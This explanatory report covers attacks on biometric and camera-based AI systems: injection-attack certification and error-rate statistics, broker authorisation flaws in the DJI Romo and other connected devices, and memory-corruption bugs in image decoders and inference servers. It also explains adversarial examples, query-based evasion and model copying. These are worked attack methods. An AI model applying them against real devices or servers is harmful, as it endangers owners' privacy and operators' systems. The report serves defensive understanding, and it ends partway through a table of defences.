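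The planned international standard, ISO/IEC 25456, builds on the European one. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection*, the project's official page, still lists it as a working draft whose comment period has closed. The test laboratory iBeta expects publication in 2027, according to *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored article in Biometric Update. In early 2026, Allgrove estimated that it would take almost two more years.

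The 2025 draft describes how such a test would work. At the "Substantial" level, the laboratory spends 25 person-days trying at least ten kinds of fake and two injection methods. At the "High" level, it spends at least 30 days trying 15 kinds of fake and three injection methods. If an attack succeeds and the laboratory can repeat it, the laboratory scores its difficulty based on time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment, access to the product, access to the victim's biometric data, and human supervision. It scores these once for discovering the attack and again for repeating it.

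Under the draft's tables, an attack scores 18 points if an expert needs ten working days to find it and a few hours to repeat it, using public information, ordinary equipment and photographs from social media. Time adds 6 + 3 points and expertise adds 5 + 4. This is in the "Basic" range of 10 to 19. "Moderate/Substantial" attacks score 30 to 39, and "High" starts at 40.

A product fails if any repeatable attack at or below its certification level succeeds. It can still earn a Substantial certificate if the laboratory defeated it with a High attack, which the draft treats as residual risk. The draft also leaves out the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms, although it says that defences against injection methods usually depend on them, so a certificate would be little evidence that a product's signatures and keys are sound.

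The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login and identity products, added a programme for remote face verification in April 2024 (*Biometrics Requirements v4.0*, 2024). The next revision, *Biometrics Requirements v4.0.1* (2024), has a clause on injection attacks that applies only to this programme. Allgrove said in early 2026 that FIDO had since added injection requirements to its programme for biometric components. By October 2026 FIDO had moved to version 5.0, which requires more test subjects at Level 2 and lower error rates in face matching.

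It is less clear how much FIDO's certificate proves about injection. FIDO Alliance's *Face Verification* page lists injection among the threats that its certification tests. But Haider, who works for a company that sells identity checks, writes in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?* that the published requirements don't oblige an independent laboratory to carry out injection attacks. Both statements could be true if FIDO accepts a vendor's documentation as evidence, so buyers should ask whether a product was tested with injection attacks or assessed from documentation.

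NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), published in final form in July 2025 as SP 800-63A-4, are the American guidelines for checking identities. They require identity services to use technical controls that increase confidence in the sensor, for example by detecting virtual cameras, emulators and jailbroken phones. Services must also examine all submitted media for signs of forgery and use authenticated, protected connections. The guidelines recommend, but do not require, authenticating the sensor itself or using device attestation. For presentation attacks, services must keep the success rate of impostor attempts below 7%. For injection attacks, they must test their image analysis and document the error rates, but NIST sets no maximum.

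### What a zero error rate proves

Two error rates summarise most tests of attack detection. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks that the system accepts as genuine. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine attempts that it treats as attacks:

APCER = accepted attacks / all attacks

BPCER = rejected genuine attempts / all genuine attempts

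*Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection* (Biometric Update, November 2026) reports that the company's iPhone software mistook none of the attacks for genuine attempts (an APCER of 0%) and 1.3% of genuine attempts for attacks (its BPCER) in CLR Labs' evaluation under CEN/TS 18099. The 0% would be stronger evidence if the laboratory tried many attacks, but the article doesn't give the number.

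If an attack has a true success rate p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still compatible with zero successes, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Testing ten kinds of fake once with each of two methods takes 20 attempts. If all 20 fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. After 100 failures the limit is about 3%, and after 300 it is about 1%. Even 1% may be too high if attacks are automated, since 10,000 attempts would then open about 100 accounts.

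The attempts are not independent. Twenty videos from the same deepfake program may all fail for one reason, and a new program might get every video through. The laboratory also chooses its attacks, so they aren't a random sample of what criminals will try. This is a good reason for the draft's rule that a product fails if it has one repeatable bypass, whatever the average. New attacks also make results go out of date, and Allgrove recommends repeating the tests regularly.

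A BPCER of 1.3% would fit four rejections in 300 genuine attempts, the smallest number of attempts the ISO/IEC draft allows. With so few attempts, the true rate could be between about 0.4% and 3.4%.

Even a low BPCER can produce many false alarms, because most applicants are honest. Suppose 100,000 people apply and 100 of them are attackers. A system that catches every attacker and wrongly flags 1.3% of the others raises about 1,400 alarms, and about 1,300 of those are for genuine customers. The draft recommends a maximum BPCER of 15%, which would mean about 15,000 false alarms in the same example.

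### Reported fraud and market forecasts

A 2026 case in Spain shows that criminals are using these methods outside the laboratory. Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* (2026) reports that police arrested a suspect in the Murcia region whom they accuse of posing as 30 people in 38 attempts to obtain digital signature certificates. The suspect allegedly combined camera injection with a live face swap and used special lighting to imitate the security features of identity documents. During a live video identification, the processing lagged for a moment and exposed the real face.

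The article doesn't report how many of the 38 attempts succeeded. According to the article, injection detection could have stopped the fraud, which is plausible, but nobody has tested it on this case. Delay exposed the suspect. It is one of the signs that NIST tells services to train their staff to notice, but better software would reduce it.

FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, warned banks about deepfake fraud in November 2024. According to Haider, its warning signs include a customer using third-party webcam software during a live check, and device or location data that don't fit the identity document. FinCEN cautions that a single sign doesn't prove fraud. Interpol reported in June 2026 that AI played a part in 55% of reported cybercrime in Africa in 2025, but that figure covers far more than injection attacks.

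Industry forecasts are much weaker evidence. Biometric Update and the consultancy Goode Intelligence sell a market report on injection detection. One Biometric Update article cites the report's forecast of more than 4 billion attacks by 2028, while another cites a forecast of just over 300 million in 2028 from the same report. The two figures may measure different things, but neither article explains the gap. The forecasts also come from companies with a product to sell, and they don't measure how much fraud occurs.

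### When the model runs on the phone

Many apps now run the model on the phone instead of sending pictures to a server. Huang, Zheng and colleagues reviewed the security of such apps in *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems* (July 2026). They treat input integrity as covering the whole path from capture to the model, so the captured data must be trustworthy and must reach the model without unwanted changes.

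A check on the camera would miss tampering with the steps that prepare a picture for the model. The app resizes the picture, may rotate it, and converts its colour values to the range the model requires. The review describes an attack in which Sang and colleagues inserted malicious code into these steps in real Android apps and repackaged the apps. The model gave worse results even though the camera and the model were unchanged.

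Huang, Zheng and colleagues consider attacker control over the input a strong and less practical assumption, because the phone's user normally decides what input the app receives. That is reasonable for an app that examines skin blemishes, because its user wants a correct answer. In face verification, however, the user may be the attacker, and controlling the input is then the easiest part of the attack. The same person may also be able to change the model's answer after the model runs, which is a good reason to make the decision on a server.

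Most of the defences in the review protect the model from theft or tampering. MMGuard, for example, ties a model to one app and prevents an altered copy from running, which adds an average of 449 milliseconds when the app starts. Its checks run in the app's own code, so an attacker who can rewrite the app may be able to remove them.

A few designs also protect part of the input path by running the model in a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that hardware isolates from the main operating system. Offline Model Guard processes data from the phone's sensors inside such an area, and LEAP gives the isolated program exclusive access to the peripherals it needs. This should make it harder for an attacker who controls only the main operating system to substitute a picture. But the review describes both designs only as preventing model theft.

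## How does a cloud link open a closed device?

The door camera sends its pictures to the manufacturer's servers, which receive only bytes from the internet. A program on a laptop can send the same bytes. A device that relies on a server is therefore closed only if the server can tell the device from an imitation. The device must also be able to tell the manufacturer's commands from a stranger's.

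The closed-environment argument of 2017 included a caveat that attackers could work out the protocol between a sensor and its cloud server. Researchers and at least one hobbyist have since done so with cameras and household robots.

### What reverse engineering recovers

Reverse engineering means working out how a product operates by examining it, without its design documents. To imitate a camera, an attacker needs the server's address, the message format and a credential that the server accepts, such as a password or key. The camera uses these, so they must be somewhere in the product. The companion app is often the easiest place to look, because anybody can download it. The device's firmware contains much of the same information, and traffic on the home network shows which servers the device contacts.

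Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined a Hookii robot lawnmower, a HOBOT window-cleaning robot and a Hypershell exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps its wearer walk. The window cleaner's app contained the robot's command format and login details for its cloud platform. The lawnmower stored its server credentials in an ordinary file, and every mower in the fleet used the same credentials.

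The exoskeleton's server gave the owner's email address and usage history to anyone who supplied the device's ID, which anyone nearby could derive from the Bluetooth address it broadcasts. The ID only identifies the device, so knowing it does not prove who is making the request.

### Why encryption does not keep the owner out

Most connected devices encrypt their traffic with TLS, which also secures web pages. TLS stops strangers on the network from reading or changing messages between two endpoints, but a camera's owner controls one of those endpoints. The camera has to assemble each message before encrypting it and store the credential it presents to the server, so an owner who can read its memory can find both.

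The owner can also intercept the app's messages. They can install a certificate on their phone that makes it trust a relay they run, which decrypts the messages and re-encrypts them before passing them on. Some apps accept only the manufacturer's certificate, but an owner who can alter the app can remove that check.

TLS can also fail to protect against strangers if the device does not check whose certificate it receives. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches's earlier study of a Unitree robot, found this check switched off for one of the robot's cloud services, which would let a man-in-the-middle pose as the server. The Hookii mower sent all its messages unencrypted, including its GPS position every 30 seconds.

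### Publishing, subscribing and permission

Many connected devices exchange messages through MQTT, a publish-and-subscribe system. Each device connects to a central server, called a broker, and publishes messages under a named topic. The broker forwards each message to every client that has subscribed to that topic.

Suppose door camera 17 publishes its status to *cameras/17/status* and subscribes to *cameras/17/commands*. The owner's app subscribes to the status topic and publishes to the commands topic. A client can also use a wildcard to subscribe to many topics at once. Without restrictions, a client that subscribes to "#" receives nearly every message that passes through the broker.

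Authentication establishes who a client is, typically with a password, token or certificate. Authorisation determines which topics that client may read from or write to. A broker can authenticate every client correctly and still give each one access to all clients' data. The consequences depend on whether the broker fails to restrict reading, writing or both.

| Missing restriction | What a logged-in stranger can do |
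|---|---|
| Subscribing to other devices' status topics | Read their data |
| Publishing to other devices' command topics | Control them |
| Publishing to other devices' status topics | Submit forged data in their name |

None of these restrictions stops an owner from publishing false data under their own camera's identity, because the broker treats it as coming from an authorised device using its own topic.

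### The DJI Romo case

In February 2026, The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* described a large authorisation failure. Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation 5 controller, so he used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers. He then extracted his robot's private token, the credential that gives an owner access to their own data, and used it in his own program. The servers responded with data from roughly 7,000 vacuums.

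Azdoufal demonstrated his access for a reporter on 10 February. In nine minutes, his laptop listed 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries and collected more than 100,000 messages. Every three seconds, each robot sent its serial number, the rooms it was cleaning, the distance it had travelled and the obstacles it had met. DJI's portable power stations used the same servers, and including them brought the total to more than 10,000 devices.

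The reporter tested the claim by asking a colleague for the 14-digit serial number of a Romo he had just reviewed. With that number, Azdoufal could see that the robot was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left. Within minutes, he had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home in another country.

The evidence for access to strangers' cameras is less direct. Azdoufal said he had tested remote control and live video with a friend. In the demonstration, he opened his own robot's video without its security PIN, but DJI had already blocked him from driving the colleague's robot or using its camera and microphone. Gonzague Dambricourt, an IT executive in France who tried a limited version of the program, said he could watch his own robot's camera before pairing the robot with the app.

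Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* reported as fact that Azdoufal had camera and microphone access to the whole fleet. The Verge's reporter saw the data and floor plan himself, but the evidence for access to strangers' video and sound is Azdoufal's account and DJI's admission that unauthorised viewing was theoretically possible.

### DJI's account and the fixes

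DJI told The Verge that it had found "a backend permission validation issue" in an internal review in late January. It released a patch on 8 February that did not reach every server handling the messages, and it released a second patch on 10 February. About half an hour before the demonstration, a DJI spokesperson had said the issue was already resolved. Azdoufal's program lost access to all robots, including his own, by the next morning.

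DJI said in a later statement, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, that two independent researchers had reported the same flaw after its own review, and that it had found no evidence of misuse of customers' data. Its earlier statement was slightly less categorical, attributing nearly all the activity to researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". Azdoufal doubts that DJI found the flaw by itself.

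DJI also objected to The Verge's description of the messages as readable in cleartext, saying that the robots had always used TLS. Both descriptions can be true, because TLS "only protects the pipe", as Azdoufal put it. It encrypted the messages on their way to the broker, which then delivered readable copies to any client it had let in.

The February patches did not fix everything he had found. DroneXL (2026) reported on 17 February that owners could still view their own robot's video without the PIN. The Verge withheld the details of another, more serious flaw to give DJI time to fix it.

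Security certificates had not prevented the problem. According to DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control*, the Romo gained three in 2025: one for ETSI EN 303 645, the European standard for connected consumer products, one for the EU's radio equipment rules, and one for the highest rating in a programme run by the test company UL Solutions. A product can have no default passwords and a secure update system, both covered by the ETSI standard, and still depend on a broker that lets every customer read every other customer's messages. DJI says a 2026 penetration test of a newer model and its app found no flaws of medium severity or above.

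Nobody in the Romo case is known to have fed a model false sensor data, such as a forged floor plan or camera picture. Azdoufal received genuine data from the robots and, by his account, could send commands to some of them. It is unclear from the reports whether the broker would have accepted forged data sent in another robot's name. The case confirms the 2017 warning that an owner can work out a device's protocol, but it provides no evidence about attacks on a model behind the server.

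### Similar flaws in other devices

The Hookii mower had a worse version of the same problem. Its broker still had a default administrator password, which gave Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues a list of 267 connected robots and permission to send commands to any of them. The mowers also shared credentials, so the broker could not tell them apart by login. An attacker could probably have published false readings in any mower's name, but the researchers did not report trying this.

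In May 2026, Azdoufal disclosed five flaws in the Meari platform, which supplies software for internet cameras sold under several brands. According to the official descriptions in releasealert.dev's *xn0tsa/nobody-puts-baby-in-a-corner* (2026), Meari's broker restricted what an ordinary account could publish but not what it could subscribe to, so any customer could receive data from other people's devices. A broker therefore needs separate rules for reading and writing.

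Two other Meari flaws made this more dangerous. runZero, the security company that coordinated the disclosure, explains in its advisory *Meari OpenAPI device status IDOR* (2026) that an attacker could collect camera IDs from the broker and look up the cameras' approximate locations without logging in. runZero's *Meari SDK hardcoded cryptographic keys* (2026) describes secret keys, shared by many copies of the apps, that could help an attacker forge requests to the servers. An attacker can use a forged request to ask for someone else's data without sending any false sensor data. The flaw's severity score reflects this, with a high rating for loss of confidentiality and none for loss of integrity.

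Only the humanoid study lists false data as a possible result. In that study, an AI agent found that the robot's broker rejected anonymous clients, but that certificates extracted from the robot might let an attacker read its data, send commands and publish "false state information". The agent did not demonstrate any of these.

| System | Read others' data | Command others' devices | Submit forged data |
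|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Romo | Yes, as The Verge saw | By Azdoufal's account | Not reported |
| Hookii mower | Yes | Yes, the researchers confirmed permission | Plausible, but not reported |
| Meari cameras | Yes | Not through the subscription flaw | Not shown |
| Unitree humanoid | Possible | Possible | Possible, but not demonstrated |

The last column may be nearly empty because nobody looked. Researchers who find that strangers can access a camera fleet have good reason to report the loss of privacy first, and testing forged data on a live service could disrupt it for other customers.

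The security company Mandiant (2021) disclosed an earlier flaw of this kind in ThroughTek's Kalay network that exposed live video, sound and device credentials. ThroughTek advertised more than 83 million active devices on its platform at the time. According to The Verge, hackers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in 2024 and used them to chase pets and shout racist abuse. But such products can have good security. South Korean agencies that examined robot vacuums in 2025 gave Samsung's and LG's high marks.

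### What AI coding assistants change

In *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, Lichtenberg (2026) presented the Romo case as a sign of an AI-driven risk to millions of Americans. One case cannot establish that, because nobody knows how long Azdoufal would have needed without the AI assistant.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave an AI agent only the names of their three robots, and it helped find 38 flaws in about seven hours of total working time. By their rough estimate, human experts would have needed 33 hours. They also cite work in which AI systems reproduced attacks on published flaws for an average of $2.77 each.

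The comparison has several weaknesses. The times are approximate and do not come from a controlled experiment. Human operators guided the agent and stepped in when tests reached the manufacturers' cloud servers. The researchers found two of the 38 flaws by reading code, without a working attack, and saw another only once. Most of the team works for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent and sells robot security. The estimate of 33 hours also conflicts with the claim in the paper's abstract that such findings would previously have taken months.

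Even a smaller saving would matter to manufacturers that rely on the obscurity of their protocols. The larger effect may be that people outside the security profession can do the work. Azdoufal says he is not a security professional, yet he found serious flaws at two companies within a few months.

The findings of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues support removing default passwords, shared credentials and commands that require no login, all of which manufacturers could have avoided long before AI assistants existed. This is simpler than giving robots their own AI agents to detect attacks and repair flaws, which the researchers conclude is necessary. Faster discovery also helps customers only if somebody fixes the flaws, and Hypershell told the researchers that it was not accepting vulnerability reports.

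### Keys, permissions and expiry dates

A server can recognise a device reliably if each device has its own secret key. In the strongest version, a protected chip creates a pair of keys during manufacture. The private key never leaves the chip, and the manufacturer records the matching public key. When the device connects, the server sends it a random number, the chip signs that number with the private key, and the server checks the signature with the public key. An attacker can't reuse a recording of an earlier login because the next random number will be different.

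An attacker who takes apart one such camera learns nothing that would let them imitate another, whereas one Hookii mower was enough to imitate the whole fleet because the mowers shared credentials. However, a hardware key does not guarantee that the images are genuine. An owner who controls the camera's software can have the chip sign a login and then send any picture over the connection. Preventing that requires proof that the sensor data themselves are authentic.

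The server has to base authorisation on the identity it has verified. If the login proves that the client is camera 17, the broker should let it publish only to camera 17's status topic and subscribe only to its command topic. An owner's account should reach only the devices registered to it, and no customer should be able to subscribe with an unrestricted wildcard. The Romo's servers failed to enforce this rule.

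Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. If a token expires after an hour, a copy from an old backup or log file no longer works, and the device can get a new token with its hardware key. Expiry would not have helped much in the Romo case, because Azdoufal was a legitimate owner and could have obtained another at any time.

Monitoring could have caught Azdoufal. In nine minutes, a robot that sends a message every three seconds produces 180 messages, but his laptop received more than 100,000. Exceeding a limit on the number of devices one account can reach would have been an even clearer signal. On Hookii's broker, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found an outside client that had been connected for 49 days and had downloaded about 725 megabytes, but they did not establish who it was.

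The simplest defence is to do without the server. TechRadar's *DJI's second-gen Romo robot vacuum* reported in September 2026 that the Romo 2 has a Local Data Mode that cuts the robot's internet connection, though DJI's page describes the mode as "coming soon". A robot in this mode should again be closed to the cloud, but its owner loses remote control and live video away from home.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

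The European Union regulates the security of connected products through its Cyber Resilience Act. The European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) confirms that the Act's reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026. Its main obligations take effect on 11 December 2027.

Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, a cloud backend counts as part of the product if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it for one of its functions, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The door camera's backend would meet this test. The Act has no exemption for small companies, but it excludes some products that other rules cover, including motor vehicles.

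From December 2027, manufacturers will have to design products to be secure, ship them with secure default settings and keep a risk assessment up to date. They will also have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter.

The reporting duties already apply, even to products sold before September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the deadlines. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability or that a severe incident has affected a product's security. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and the final report on an exploited vulnerability 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For a severe incident, Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability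 And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the final deadline as one month after the 72-hour notification. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Had these duties applied in February, they might not have required DJI to report the Romo flaw. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026), a vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that someone used it without the system owner's permission. A flaw's seriousness alone does not trigger the duty. DJI's "handful of potential exceptions" could have met the test if its records showed that any were intruders. DJI might also have had to report a severe incident, since that category includes events that can weaken a product's protection of sensitive data. It is less clear whether a flaw that researchers find and the company fixes would count as an incident.

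## What can forged sensor data do to the server and its model?

An attacker who can imitate the door camera can send any bytes to the manufacturer's server. The simplest attack is to submit an ordinary photograph of a resident, which requires no software flaw. A malformed file can do more damage by crashing the server or giving the attacker control of it. A picture with calculated pixel values can make the model give a wrong answer, and a long series of pictures can reveal enough about the model to copy it.

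### A bitmap that took over a program

In 2017, Xiao and colleagues listed 15 flaws in libraries that Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch depended on, all with numbers in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Eleven were in OpenCV, a widely used computer vision library. The paper lists 12 of the 15 as causing crashes or denial of service, where a program stops responding, and three as overflows, which can be more serious. Caffe alone relied on 137 libraries, so developers who used it also shipped a lot of image-reading code written by others.

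One flaw in OpenCV was in how it read bitmap files. A bitmap with few colours starts with a palette, a numbered list of colours, and stores each pixel as a number from that list. OpenCV reserved 1,024 bytes for the palette, enough for 256 colours at four bytes each. The file states how many colours its palette has, and OpenCV copied that many without checking that they would fit. A file that claimed 1,000 colours would make OpenCV write 4,000 bytes, 2,976 of them past the end of the reserved space.

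Those extra bytes overwrite whatever the program stores in the adjacent memory. Xiao and colleagues found that this let them write to any memory address they chose. With a crafted picture, they made a sample image classifier for Caffe open a remote shell, a command line that an attacker can use from another computer.

### Changing the answer without fooling the model

A model's answer is a number in memory, so an attacker who can corrupt memory may not need to fool the model. Xiao and colleagues suggested that the attacker could overwrite the stored result, or divert the program so that it skips the model or runs the model's parts in the wrong order. A malformed picture could then make the door camera's server report a match that the model did not produce. They did not demonstrate these uses of the bugs, although anyone with a remote shell could probably change the answer too.

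In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) demonstrated evasion through a software bug. They used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and records the ones that crash it. A wrong answer does not normally cause a crash, so they modified OpenCV's face-detection example to crash when it found no face and to exit normally when the image-reading code crashed. The fuzzer therefore recorded exactly the pictures in which the program no longer detected the face. They called this steered fuzzing.

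The fuzzer started from a head-and-shoulders photograph and tried 10.1 million variations before it produced a valid JPEG in which OpenCV found no face. Google Photos displayed the picture correctly, but OpenCV decoded it wrongly, so the detector never received a proper image of the face. Retraining the detector would not help, because the error occurs before detection starts. The method worked in all five trials, and the finished file works on the first attempt.

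Stevens and colleagues also attacked Malheur, a program that sorts reports on malicious software into groups. A corrupted archive overwrote the table of measurements that Malheur kept in memory, including entries from files the attacker had not supplied. On a server that handles many cameras in one process, a similar bug could let one customer's picture change another customer's result. However, the researchers made the attack easier by turning off address space layout randomisation (ASLR), a standard protection that puts a program's data at unpredictable addresses.

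They also warned about NaN ("not a number"), a value that computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Calculations that include a NaN usually produce another one, and every greater-than or less-than comparison with it is false. A program that rejects a face if its distance from the stored face is above a limit would therefore accept a face whose distance is NaN. Pixels stored as whole numbers cannot be NaN, but a server that accepts accelerometer readings or preprocessed pictures as decimal numbers might receive one.

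Stevens and colleagues wrote that OpenCV's maintainers had acknowledged the three bugs they had found, but Xiao and colleagues wrote that the developers had not confirmed them. Bugs that only changed a program's answers got less attention than crashes. According to Stevens and colleagues, these bugs received no CVE numbers, and maintainers marked many of them as "WONTFIX".

### Why fuzzing finds little inside a model

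*Summoning Demons* used a coverage-guided fuzzer, which alters an input, runs the program on it and checks which parts of the code ran. If the input reached new code, the fuzzer keeps it as a starting point for further changes. This works well on a file decoder, which has separate code for each colour format, compression method and optional field.

Nearly every image takes the same path through a neural network, so the fuzzer gets almost no sign that one input is more promising than another. Xiao and colleagues gave division by zero as an example of a simple error it would probably miss.

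A program might adjust each picture's contrast by dividing by the standard deviation of its pixels. A uniform picture has a standard deviation of zero, so the division fails. The fuzzer could make a picture more and more uniform without reaching any new code, so it would get no feedback to guide it toward the error. A tester who knows the formula can find the error at once with an all-black picture.

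Steered fuzzing lets the fuzzer detect a wrong answer but still gives it little guidance on how to reach one through the model. In the face-detection test, the bug was in the JPEG decoder, where coverage does guide the fuzzer.

### Flaws in inference servers in 2025 and 2026

An inference server is a program that runs models and returns their answers over a network. In August 2025, NVIDIA released version 25.07 of Triton, a widely deployed inference server, to fix several serious flaws. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes two that an engineer at the security company found.

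Triton kept a list of the pieces in which each request arrived, using 16 bytes per piece. It stored this list on the stack, a small area of memory for temporary data, without limiting the list's length. A sender could split a request into so many tiny pieces that the list overflowed the stack and crashed the server. A 3-megabyte request was enough to do this to a server with default settings, which did not require a login. At least one of the bugs was more than five years old.

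Both flaws scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but the engineer tried and failed to run commands on the server. In the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA rates the technical impact of one flaw as "partial" and lists no exploitation. The evidence therefore shows only that an attacker can easily shut down a server, though NVIDIA did not rule out a takeover.

Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a more direct route to a takeover. Triton exchanges data with its Python models through an area of shared memory with a secret name. An oversized request triggered an error message that included this name. Customers could name a memory area for Triton to use for inputs and outputs, and Triton did not check that the area belonged to them. An attacker who supplied the secret name could therefore read and change the server's internal data with ordinary requests.

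Wiz, a cloud security company, says this could lead to full control of the server and manipulated model responses, but it withheld the last steps of the attack. NVIDIA's official entry, *CVE-2025-23319* (MITRE, 2025), confirms that attackers might run code or tamper with data in all versions before 25.07. It gives a severity score of 8.1 and rates the attack as complex. On 6 August 2025, two days after the fix, CISA listed no exploitation.

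A third team found a related flaw for the hacking contest Pwn2Own. According to Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), an attacker could combine it with other flaws to run code with full administrator rights without logging in.

None of these Triton flaws required a malformed image, but a flaw in vLLM, a server for large language models that can also process images and video, is closer to the 2017 bitmap. When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned an error message containing a memory address, which cut the number of possible guesses under ASLR from about 4 billion to about eight. *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, confirms that the flaw affected versions from 0.8.3 up to, but not including, 0.14.1.

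The attacker could then exploit an overflow in a video decoder that vLLM used. Video files often store brightness for every pixel but colour at half the width and height, so a colour layer needs only a quarter of the space. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) explains that a field in the file could make the decoder write the brightness layer into the space for a colour layer. For a 150-by-64-pixel frame, it wrote 9,600 bytes into a 2,400-byte space. As with the palette, the decoder used a value from the file without checking that the data would fit.

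Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw 9.8 and confirms that it depends on a separate decoder bug, CVE-2025-9951. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds that only servers running a video model are affected. Requiring an access key did not fully protect those servers, because one route processed the video before checking the key.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-24214* (2026) records one of the later flaws, an integer overflow in Triton's connection to DALI, an NVIDIA library that decodes and prepares media for models. In an integer overflow, a result is too large for the space a program uses to store it. For example, a picture of 70,000 by 70,000 pixels has 4.9 billion pixels, but a 32-bit counter starts again from zero after about 4.29 billion, so the program might reserve space for only 605 million. The entry does not identify which calculation overflows. An attacker would need an account and some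 action by another user.

Debian's *CVE-2026-24213* lists another DALI flaw that could let an attacker read memory outside the intended area. In August 2026, Canada's Cyber Centre warned of more vulnerabilities in Triton versions before 26.05 in *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-830)*.

These sources show that the 2017 warning about decoders still applies to current servers, and that an attacker may be able to exploit the server before it opens the picture. None of them describes an attack through an imitated camera.

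### Adversarial examples sent as data

A valid picture can still deceive the model. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published a simple way to calculate such a picture in 2014, now known as the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original picture, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. The gradient ∇ₓL shows how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. The method uses only the gradient's sign, so it changes every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the loss.

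A toy face check multiplies each of a picture's four pixels by a weight, adds the results, and accepts the visitor as a resident if the total is above zero. The picture shows a stranger, so raising the total pushes the check toward wrongly accepting them. To raise it, the attacker brightens pixels with positive weights and darkens pixels with negative ones, each by 7 brightness levels out of a possible 255.

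| Pixel | Weight | Original value | Altered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 107 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 90 | 83 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 120 | 127 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 130 | 123 |
| Total score | | −8 | 0.4 |

The score rises by 7 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 8.4, just enough for the check to accept the stranger. A real picture needs a much smaller change to each pixel because it has many more pixels. With 307,200 pixels and weights that average 0.0001 in size, changing every pixel by one level would move the score by about 31.

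A real camera often destroys such a small pattern. If a slightly blurred lens averages pixels 1 and 2, and pixels 3 and 4, the original and altered pictures both become 95, 95, 125, 125, and the attack disappears. Lighting changes and the ISP's processing can also spoil a fine pattern.

An attacker who sends data directly to the server avoids all of this. The server receives the exact values, and the same file should get the same answer every time. If the server accepts only JPEGs or shrinks every picture, the attacker can apply the same steps themselves and adjust the pattern until it still works afterward.

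An attacker may not need this precision to fool the door camera, because an ordinary photograph of a resident could be enough. An adversarial example is more useful if the attacker has no such photograph, if a person will also look at the picture, or if the aim is to hide somebody from a model that searches for them.

### Learning from the server's answers

To use the formula directly, an attacker needs the model's weights, which the manufacturer keeps on its server. An attacker without the weights can use the server's answers instead. In the toy example, the original picture scores −8. If the attacker raises the first pixel by one level, the score becomes −7.5, so the first weight must be 0.5. The attacker can find all four weights with five queries, one for the original picture and one for each pixel.

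At one query per pixel, a frame of 307,200 pixels would take 307,201 queries. Better methods change many pixels at a time. *Square Attack*, which Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020, changes random square areas of a picture and keeps the changes that bring the model closer to an error. It needed about 200 queries on average to fool one standard photo classifier and about 70 to fool another. However, any wrong label counted as a success, and making a model recognise one particular person is usually harder.

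These methods rely on a detailed score. If the server returns only "match" or "no match", the attacker can start with one accepted and one rejected picture and blend them to find where the answer changes. Each query halves the remaining range, so ten queries locate the change to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two pictures. The attacker then searches nearby for an accepted picture that looks more like the rejected one. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer designed *SurFree* (2021) to do this with a few hundred to a thousand queries.

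An attacker can also copy a model by querying it repeatedly. The five queries that reveal the toy model's weights are enough to rebuild it exactly. For a real network, the attacker sends many pictures, records the answers and trains a second model to reproduce them. Stevens and colleagues cite work by Papernot and colleagues, who built such approximate copies in 2016. The copy may be valuable, and the attacker can also use it to calculate adversarial examples without contacting the server. Some of those examples will also fool the original, so the final attack may take only one message to the server.

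### What each defence stops

The table shows the effect of common server-side defences on each kind of attack.

| Defence | Malformed input | Adversarial examples | Model copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strict, fixed format | Blocks most malformed files | No effect | No effect |
| Isolated decoder | Limits the damage | No effect | No effect |
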